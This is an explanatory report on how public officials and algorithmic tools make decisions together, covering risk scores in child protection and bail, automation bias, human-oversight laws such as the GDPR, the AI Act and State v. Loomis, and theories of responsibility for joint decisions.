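# Governing public decisions made jointly by officials and AI tools

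## How officials and AI tools make decisions together

Public officials now make many decisions with help from computer systems. A judge setting bail sees a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court, a caseworker sees a score for a family, and a minister's adviser asks a chatbot to summarise a file. In each case a person still makes the final decision, and the system supplies algorithmic advice, which may be a score, a recommendation or a text. The official can follow this advice or depart from it, which is called overriding it.

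Officials used algorithms to help make decisions before the current wave of AI. Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976, as McKay reported in *Who decides?* (2025). By 2020 every US state used an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system, according to a survey that Albright (2025) cites in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Most of these tools produce a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely an outcome is for a person or case. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text on request, such as a summary of a file or a draft letter. AI agents carry out a series of actions by themselves, some of them in other computer systems.

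### One report, from hotline to decision

The parts of a joint decision are easy to see in child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe how a large Colorado county handled reports of abuse and neglect during their randomised trial of a risk score.

A report begins with a call to a hotline. About three quarters of callers are people the law requires to report, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. A hotline worker records the allegation, and most reports go to a team that meets the next weekday morning. The team has about five social workers, at least one of them a supervisor. One member looks up the family's records, including earlier reports and contact with the criminal justice system, while another types the main points into a shared document. A member, usually the supervisor, opens the tool only after someone has read the full allegation aloud. The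 tool shows a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displays the household's highest score most prominently. The team then talks until everyone agrees on what to do. It sends an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. The investigator, who cannot access the tool, visits the home and decides whether to recommend services or, in extreme situations, to remove a child. Families the team decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

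The score estimates the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The developers chose that outcome because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records, although placement also involves discretion. They trained the model on roughly 500,000 past referrals of children, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The model does not use the new allegation, so a child with no history can score low even when the call clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The score can also be high for a family with a long history when the call describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. The county's workers reviewed such examples before the trial began.

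In this county the tool only makes predictions, but software could be used at several other points in the process. Before the meeting, it could rank the morning's reports, which would determine which ones the team sees first, or sees at all. A chatbot could summarize the family's records, which a team member now does by hand, but the team would be unlikely to discuss anything the summary left out. After making its prediction, the tool could also recommend an investigation. Once the team has decided, a chatbot could draft the written reasons, but a fluent draft might misdescribe how the team deliberated.

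Officials can check some of this more easily than the rest. A supervisor who doubts a score can see it and question it, but nobody on the team can object to the ranking of a case they never see, or notice that a summary left out a fact they didn't know. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that what the user sees often depends on a series of smaller analytical choices the system has already made.

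### Prediction, recommendation and rule

Albright describes four arrangements, ordered by how much they leave to the official. In the first, the official receives no algorithmic information. In the second, the official receives a prediction, and in the third, a prediction and an explicit recommendation. In the fourth, a rule turns the algorithm's output directly into the outcome, and no official has any discretion.

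People easily confuse the two middle steps, prediction and recommendation, because they tend to call everything in both "the algorithm". A prediction estimates what will happen, and a recommendation adds a judgement about what to do, which statistics alone cannot supply. In the Colorado county, a score of 15 corresponded to a 14 percent chance of removal from home. To decide whether that chance justifies sending an investigator to the family's home, an agency has to weigh the harm of a needless visit against the harm of a missed case, so two agencies could accept the same prediction and make opposite recommendations.

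Albright used data from Kentucky to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. From March 2011 the state scored defendants on twelve questions, including whether they had another case pending and whether they had missed court before. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the category but not the score. In June 2011 the legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the scoring formula stayed the same. Judges then had a recommendation of leniency for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14.

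For cases near that line, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a larger figure, but Albright adjusts for the fact that the same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had been using in only about 80 percent of cases. The result is consistent with judges trying to avoid blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have come back to court. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame if the release goes wrong, so the judge risks less by being lenient.

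The same tool can offer only a prediction in one case and a strong recommendation in another. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a child-protection score since August 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), when a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the call screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. When a household scores 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the software preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. In the remaining cases, the screener sees the number and no default. A manager who lowered the threshold from 18 to 17 would therefore move some families from a prediction to a recommendation without changing the model.

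How a score is described also matters. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, while the department's 2024 paper describes it as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal. These are different events, because a child can suffer harm that no court hears of. A screener who treats the score as a measure of harm will infer more from it than the model can support.

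### In, on and over the loop

Officials and vendors usually describe the human's role in joint decisions with a loop metaphor. A human *in the loop* must approve each output before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by default and can stop or change what it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses human *over the loop* for someone who sets the objectives and reviews overall performance without following individual cases.

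*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person as in the loop (a "gate") if the decision would not happen without their action, and on the loop (a "switch") if it would happen even if they did nothing. On this view, a system that acts once the user approves differs in kind from one that gives the user thirty seconds to object, even though older scales of automation place the two next to each other. The Colorado team is in the loop. The Allegheny supervisor is in the loop if the preselected investigation needs a sign-off, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

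Official documents use "in", "on", "over" and "out of the loop" inconsistently, so readers have to check how each document defines them. The Australian government's *Key terms* defines "in", "on" and "out of the loop", using "out of" for systems that decide with no human interaction, but has no entry for "over". Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, used "over the loop" in its 2020 governance framework for a supervisory role that many others would call "on". Baum and Laux avoid this problem by classifying the corrective roles by when a person acts. A person can intervene while the system runs, review its records afterwards and adjust it for the future, or set limits on it in advance. Allegheny's managers exercised control in advance when they set thresholds that applied to thousands of families whose files they would never open.

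None of these labels shows that the person does anything useful. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop by any definition but oversees nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" has become a way to make a system sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound clean, and that it hides what the person does in practice. Meaningful human oversight of public decisions requires a person to review the system's output and have the power to change or stop it. Reviewers have that power only if they have the time, information and authority to disagree.

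### Too much reliance, too little, and uneven reliance

Even a reviewer with real power can use advice badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In the Colorado meeting, a team would show this bias if it heard an alarming allegation, saw a score of 2 and moved on to the next report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard advice that would have improved a decision. An example of algorithm aversion is a supervisor who has stopped looking at the scores and so overlooks a pattern spread over nine old reports.

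An official shows selective adherence by accepting a score more readily when it fits a prior belief or stereotype. This is harder to spot, because the official still follows the advice some of the time. A team might accept high scores for families from one neighbourhood and argue over equally high scores from another. Its overall rate of agreement with the tool could look reasonable, so a manager would find the problem only by comparing agreement across groups of families. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used the term in the title of a 2022 paper on AI in public sector decisions.

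Most of these arrangements are set up in the hope of complementarity, meaning that human and machine together do better than either alone. A tool that lifts a poor decision-maker to a middling level has helped, but there is no complementarity if the tool would have done better by itself. Putting a person and a model in the same process does not guarantee complementarity. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work which holds that designers should identify a concrete source for it, such as access to different information. The Colorado design has such a source because the model condenses years of records that a team can hardly absorb in a few minutes, while the team hears the new allegation, which the model never receives.

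### Thinking spread over people and tools

All of these terms assume that the official's judgement and the machine's output are formed separately and then combined. Some writers doubt that the two can be separated so neatly, and speak instead of a shared cognitive environment. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a team on the bridge of a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole team and its instruments as a single system that thinks. Hutchins argued that a person working with a tool can have abilities quite unlike those the same person has without it, and that a group can have abilities that nobody could predict from its members.

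The theory of distributed cognition focuses on how information moves. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, describe thinking as spread across the members of a group, between minds and physical objects, and over time, with the products of earlier work changing later work. In one of their examples, pilots seldom think of their airspeed as a number and instead look at where the needle on the dial sits relative to the speeds that matter. Designers had not understood this, so when manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital strip, they removed features that pilots relied on.

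In the Colorado meeting, the tool displayed both a score from 1 to 20 and the probability behind it, but the workers seem to have discussed only the score. A score of 15 is three quarters of the way up the scale, but it stands for a 14 percent chance of removal, while a 20 stands for 48 percent. The workers knew that the scale was uneven, but the score they discussed still made a middling probability sound high. Any report the county records also becomes part of the history that the model uses to calculate the family's next score.

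Chatbots can have this effect earlier, before anyone has settled what the question is. Intelligence analysts, for example, spend much of their effort forming and comparing explanations. Better sensors and faster computers mostly gave them more to read, but a chatbot can also supply explanations. An analyst might ask one to summarise a month of reporting on a border region and list possible reasons for a build-up of troops. If the list omits a reason, the analyst may never test it, even though nobody decided to reject it. Confident prose can also make a thin explanation look well supported. A reviewer may be unable to tell which sentences in the draft express the analyst's judgement and which came from the chatbot. Junior analysts who take every early question to the chatbot also have fewer arguments with senior colleagues, and those arguments help analysts learn the work.

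An override is a weak safeguard against an AI tool's influence on how people form judgments, since there is no single piece of advice to reject. Baum and Laux describe people who think "through" a system rather than merely with it. In their example, long use of a warning system has shaped a hospital clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can overrule an alert and still be relying on what they learned from using the system.

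Governing these decisions raises three questions. Do officials correct the tool when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right? Does the tool change how officials think, even when they overrule it? And when a decision harms someone, who is accountable: the official who made it, the managers who set the threshold, the legislature that wrote the recommendation, or the developers who built the tool?

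## What laws and official rules ask of the human reviewer

Most rules on algorithmic advice assume that an official can tell when the tool is wrong. Legislators rarely cite evidence for that assumption, so their texts show what governments expect of reviewers but not how well reviewers do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 such documents from around the world and sorted them by the role each gives to the human. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned contested American risk scores, either those used by criminal courts and corrections agencies or Allegheny County's child-protection score.

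### Three approaches to human oversight

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Their model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Kenya and Argentina follow it in banning such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected. Twelve of the laws and bills let a person ask for a human to review the case after the machine has decided.

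Fourteen documents insist on human discretion. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, for example, stressed that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, which developed the criminal-justice risk score COMPAS, acknowledged that the score can be wrong and told agencies to encourage staff to override it when their professional judgement differed. Green notes that agencies and vendors made these statements under heavy public criticism and presented discretion as a safeguard.

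Seven documents go further and say that human input must be "meaningful". A Washington State law requires meaningful human review when agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that the GDPR's limits still apply to a decision that a human has merely rubber-stamped.

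None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three requirements running through them:

- Reviewers must be able to disagree with the tool, which takes both the competence and the authority to override it.
- They must understand how the tool works and reaches its results.
- They must not depend on the tool, and must weigh all the other information that bears on the case.

An agency can meet one of these requirements and miss another. The child-protection team in Colorado hears the allegation before seeing the model's score and can ignore the score, but its members are less able to understand how the model produced the score.

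The counts cover only the documents Green collected, so they are a poor guide to how common each approach is. Green searched for recent bills on AI and privacy, followed up on academic and press reports, and added papers on tools already known to be controversial. Ten of the fourteen documents that stress discretion come from this last group.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law with suitable safeguards, and public bodies mostly rely on the last. The article does not specify who should review a decision, but under the Working Party's guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

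An agency can easily get around the word "solely", read literally, by adding a clerk to approve every output, because it can then say that a human took part. Green argues that the rule may even encourage agencies to add such reviewers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit information company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the figure to banks, which decide whether to lend. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that they do. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation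 that a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges feared that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reproduces their warning of a gap in protection if the law treated the score as mere preparation and only the bank's act as a decision.

Under the ruling, whether a score counts as the decision depends on how much weight it carries, even if a bank employee is involved. By the same reasoning, if a welfare office rejects nearly every applicant with a bad score from an outside body, that score could count as the decision. The court did not say how often an organisation must follow a score before the score plays a determining role. Because the case involved two organisations, it is less clear how the reasoning applies to an agency that both produces a score and acts on it.

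The Working Party and the British regulator both warned that regulators may treat a decision as solely automated if reviewers almost always agree with the tool. Reviewers may agree that often because they are rubber-stamping or because the tool is usually right. To tell which, an inspector would need to know what the reviewers did when the tool was wrong.

The GDPR may change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments in October 2026 and still had to hold talks with the European Parliament.

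### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any tool it classes as high-risk, including one that only advises a human. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission had not finalized the guidelines by late November 2026. Some tools that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work can fall outside the class, but never tools that profile people, as many risk scores do.

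Article 14 deals with design, and its main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the tool. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names
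- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the tool, must give the reviewer's job to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

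The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can do great harm.

Neither article specifies what happens if a trained and authorised reviewer approves everything. A regulator could act against an agency that gave the job to untrained staff. In some countries it could also fine the agency, because the Act lets each member state decide how far public bodies can be fined. It would be harder to show that a competent reviewer had stopped paying attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) makes the related argument that the Act's focus on providers does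 not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, a provider can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the agency decides how much time a caseworker has for each file.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A tool already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency could therefore keep using an unaltered risk-scoring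 tool outside these rules for more than three and a half years from now.

The Omnibus also softened employers' general duty to train staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent to do so (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

### Britain, Canada and the US government

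The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister can specify by regulation that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful, but the Act does not list the skills or powers that a reviewer needs.

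A token review has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. An EU agency that cannot show real human involvement needs one of Article 22's exceptions. In Britain, solely automated decisions are generally lawful, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. A British agency must tell people about the decision, let them make their case and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. If the first review is a token one, it is therefore up to the person affected to know about these rights and use them. Green makes the same complaint about rights to human review in general, because the person must act after the harm has begun and may wait a long time for a remedy.

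Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, bases the required human role on a decision's likely impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions likely to have a high or very high impact need "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human". The directive also requires agencies to train staff to review, explain and oversee the system. The rule on final decisions contains no test of whether the person did more than accept the system's result.

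US federal agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in the EU's draft guidelines, a tool can fall into this class even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must train the people who operate the tool to interpret its output, provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not require a human to approve every output. Its main sanction is that an agency must stop using a high-impact tool that fails the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum binds federal executive agencies, but not the state courts and county offices that use many of the best-known risk scores.

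### State v. Loomis

The best-known state court ruling on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing had violated his right to due process. The court allowed judges to consider such scores if a list of known concerns about the tool accompanies them. The score may not determine the sentence, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

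The reviewer in Loomis's case was a judge, and judges have more authority and independence than almost any other officials who receive algorithmic advice. If a judge let the score settle the sentence, the defendant could appeal. However, an appeal court can usually examine only the reasons the judge gave, and a judge can sincerely give independent reasons for a sentence that the score influenced. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

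Green finds this reasoning hard to reconcile with using the tool at all, because a score cannot improve sentencing if it may only accompany sentences that the judge would have imposed anyway. The court also assumed that judges know how much a score has influenced them. In an earlier case, *Malenchik v. State*, an Indiana court likewise trusted trial judges to give such scores appropriate weight.

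| Rule | Who reviews | Powers | If review is a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with *OQ v Land Hessen* (EU) | Not named; guidance expects authority and competence | Change the decision | The decision counts as solely automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU; Annex III uses from December 2027) | People with competence, training, authority and support | Disregard, override or reverse the output; stop the system | No specific rule; the agency is in breach if it chose unqualified people or failed to support them |
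| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Not named; involvement must be "meaningful" | Not listed | The decision counts as solely automated, which is generally lawful with safeguards |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada, 2021 wording) | A human, for high-impact and very-high-impact decisions | Make the final decision | No test for this |
| M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Trained operators | Oversee and intervene, as suits the use | The agency must stop using a tool that fails the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver |
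| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | The sentencing judge | Give the score any weight short of determining the sentence | The defendant can appeal |

### Green's two objections

Green first objects that people cannot do what these rules require. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, which was the staff's job before.

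Green then examines each requirement for meaningful review. People in most high-stakes settings can already override the tool, but they tend to do it badly. For instance, judges in several US jurisdictions often detained defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing. Explanations of how a tool works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Reviewers are also supposed to judge independently, but automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the tool, and risk scores lead people to give risk more weight without noticing.

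This is a strong case against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't prove that oversight must fail. Some of the evidence comes from simulated decisions by participants who were not officials. Green also cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's tool in which staff overrode many of its errors, and leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. One promising technique is to have officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice.

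The second objection is that a human reviewer makes a poor tool look safe. A legislature worried about an inaccurate score can require human review and approve the score anyway. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using any tool that officials would constantly need to override. Vendors and managers can also claim credit for the tool's precision, then point to the human reviewer when someone questions the tool. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive, but answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion". After facial recognition led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the system.

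This objection would partly hold even if the first proved wrong, because a reviewer who caught most errors could still draw blame away from the managers who chose the tool. Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool publicly before they use it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. Green's examples show officials and companies citing human judgement when they defend a system, but not that an agency would have rejected the system if it could not have promised a reviewer, which is harder to establish.

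### What the newer rules change

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's survey covered an earlier generation of rules. It included the AI Act only as a proposal and predates the SCHUFA ruling, the British statute and M-25-21. Demands for competence, training, authority and support have replaced the bare demand for "a human". The newer texts also address part of the second objection. Under the EU's draft guidelines and the US memorandum, adding a reviewer does not exempt a tool from scrutiny, and the AI Act sets requirements for both the tool and the person overseeing it.

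Laws can secure a reviewer's authority more easily than the reviewer's attention. A law can give a caseworker the right to override a score and forbid managers to punish its use, and an inspector can check both. It is harder to ensure that the caseworker notices a wrong score. In *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance*, Alibašić (2026) argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets conditions for oversight without the procedures that would make it meaningful, and cites research in which awareness of automation bias was not enough to counteract it. The main European provisions have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows from experience whether they produce better reviewers.

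Much of the dispute depends on facts that researchers can check. They can measure whether officials' overrides fix more errors than they introduce, and whether training or more time improves that ratio. They can also compare decisions made with and without a score to see whether judges can limit its influence, as the court assumed in *Loomis*. It is harder to find out whether a promise of human review leads agencies to adopt worse tools, because that requires knowing what they would have done without it.

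Some arguments for human review do not depend on accuracy. Many of the rules invoke dignity and the idea that a decision should respond to the individual. Someone who loses a benefit may be entitled to put their case to a person who can change the outcome, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes on average. A reviewer who approves every AI recommendation does not give them that opportunity.

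## Who is responsible for a joint decision

Philosophers and political scientists disagree about whether the human reviewer deserves the blame when a joint decision turns out to be wrong.

A cleaner applies for housing benefit. The agency has bought a tool that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. The cleaner's employer has just paid six months of back pay at once, which the tool counts as one month's ordinary wages, so it recommends refusal. The payslip that explains the payment is on page 14 of the file, but the caseworker, who has four minutes per file, reads only the summary page and approves the refusal. The cleaner falls behind on the rent. A manager set the four-minute target, and the minister approved the purchase to clear a backlog. The vendor knew from its own tests that the tool misread back pay, and disclosed this in a technical annex that nobody at the agency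 read.

### Cause, blame, compensation and accountability

Asking who was responsible for this refusal combines four questions. The first is who caused it. All four people contributed, since the refusal would probably not have happened without the signature, the target, the purchase and the fault. The second is who deserves blame, which requires more than having contributed. The third is who owes the cleaner money. The agency owes the unpaid benefit because the law entitled the cleaner to it, even if every employee was careful. The fourth is who has to account for the decision, which means explaining and justifying it to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A minister may have to do this in parliament even if they never saw the refusal.

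According to the political theorist Dennis Thompson in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options, so it is still fair to ask whether they picked a reasonable one.

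The caseworker did not know about the back pay but had some control over the outcome, because they could have turned to page 14. The summary page did not show which files needed extra attention, so the caseworker had little idea which ones to read more closely. At an average of four minutes per file, taking ten minutes on one file in ten leaves three minutes and twenty seconds for each of the other nine.

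### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that with some machines nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias starts from ordinary products, where the manufacturer transfers control to users by explaining in an operating manual what the product will do. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This division of responsibility works only if somebody can predict how the product behaves in normal use.

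A machine that keeps learning after delivery removes that basis for holding someone responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias says that programmers lose control gradually. When they write every line of a program, they can inspect and correct it. With a neural network, they can only feed in test cases and watch the results, and if the network also learns during use, those tests go out of date. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that for some harms it would be unjust to blame anyone.

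The argument does not apply to the simpler tools that agencies use. Anyone can check the sum behind a Kentucky defendant's score, for example. Even a complex model stays the same after release if its developers have stopped training it, so an agency can run it on old files and count the errors. The benefit tool misreads back pay every time, and its vendor knew this. It would be more like Matthias's lift if it retrained itself each night on the caseworkers' decisions, and their hurried approvals gradually produced a fault that neither the vendor nor the agency had seen.

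Matthias also deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. An agency can pay the cleaner without first finding someone at fault. Matthias allows for this when discussing accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

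### The choice to use the tool

The best reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. An agency may not be able to predict which files a tool will get wrong, but it can know that the tool will get some wrong, and it decides whether to accept that. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) compares this to deciding an important matter by tossing a coin. People who do so know that the result is random, and they cannot blame the coin. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) points to aviation and pharmaceuticals, where investigators can rarely trace a harm fully to its source but still hold people responsible for how they designed, deployed and governed the product.

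Matthias and Thompson hold nearly opposite views on whether statistical knowledge is enough for blame. Matthias argues in a footnote that it is not. Knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will avoid an error, so Matthias thinks it does not help settle who is responsible. Thompson argues that executives can be blamed if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if they did not foresee what a particular subordinate would do.

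Thompson's standard is closer to how people judge officials in other fields. A health minister who approves a vaccination programme cannot predict which patients will react badly, but must know roughly how many will and have treatment ready for them. By the same standard, an agency that bought the benefit tool without testing it on a thousand old files is to blame for the refusals that followed, even though nobody there could have predicted that the cleaner would be among them.

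The reply has limits. Suppose the agency had tested the tool, found that it made fewer mistakes than caseworkers working alone, and set up quick appeals. Using the tool would then have been reasonable even if it led to one wrong refusal, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that refusal. The agency would still owe the money and an explanation. Whether to call this a responsibility gap is largely a matter of words, because blameless accidents happened long before machine learning. The coin comparison also fits the minister much better than the caseworker. Someone who tosses a coin has chosen to rely on chance, but the caseworker did not choose the tool and may not have been allowed to work without it.

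### Many hands

Public agencies had trouble assigning blame long before they used AI tools. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson rejects two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation, because both ignore what each person did.

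The alternative is to examine individuals and refuse some of their excuses. Thompson does not accept "someone else would have done it", because everyone could say the same and nobody would be left to hold responsible. The caseworker is therefore not excused just because any colleague, given the same four minutes, would probably have signed the same refusal. It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. Everybody had a part in the cleaner losing a benefit, but the warning about back pay never reached anyone who could act on it because the vendor's staff put it in an annex and the buyer did not read the annex.

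Even a careful search may not find enough blame to match the harm. If the tool wrongly refused three thousand people, the causes might be just one unread document and one optimistic target. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint people in advance to look for faults in how the organisation works and fix them or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear who is to blame for the next failure. These people need to be independent of the managers they watch and to know the organisation in detail, but these needs conflict because much of that knowledge comes from friendly colleagues. The benefit agency could give this job to an official who re-examines a sample of refusals every month and has the power to suspend the tool.

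### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, fears that blame will fall on the wrong person, whereas Thompson fears that it will disappear among many people. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the technology, and so protect the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

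One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when it had to come down for the aircraft to recover. The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

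Elish also examines the standards regulators use to certify autopilots, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself goes badly, only the pilot can have failed under these standards. A caseworker using a tool that only makes recommendations is in much the same position, since only the caseworker's name is on the refusal letter.

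Elish accepts that the pilots made a fatal error but objects to how much of the blame they received. Operators do not always receive excessive blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed technicians that no dose had been delivered, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of this blame right after a highly publicised accident. Benefit errors usually emerge slowly, which should give caseworkers some protection, although a single shocking case in the news could remove it.

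Elish draws on a handful of well-known accidents and mostly American press coverage. This evidence shows that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for people to be properly in control of an automated system, and so responsible for what it does. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but say their account applies equally to automated decisions based on machine learning.

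Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts changed. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

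The benefit tool fails a similar test. The law treats six months' back pay differently from a large monthly wage, but the tool makes the same recommendation for both. However, the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people in it. If the manager's target had allowed ten minutes per file, the caseworker might have found the payslip, and the agency's decision would then have reflected the difference even though the tool's recommendation did not.

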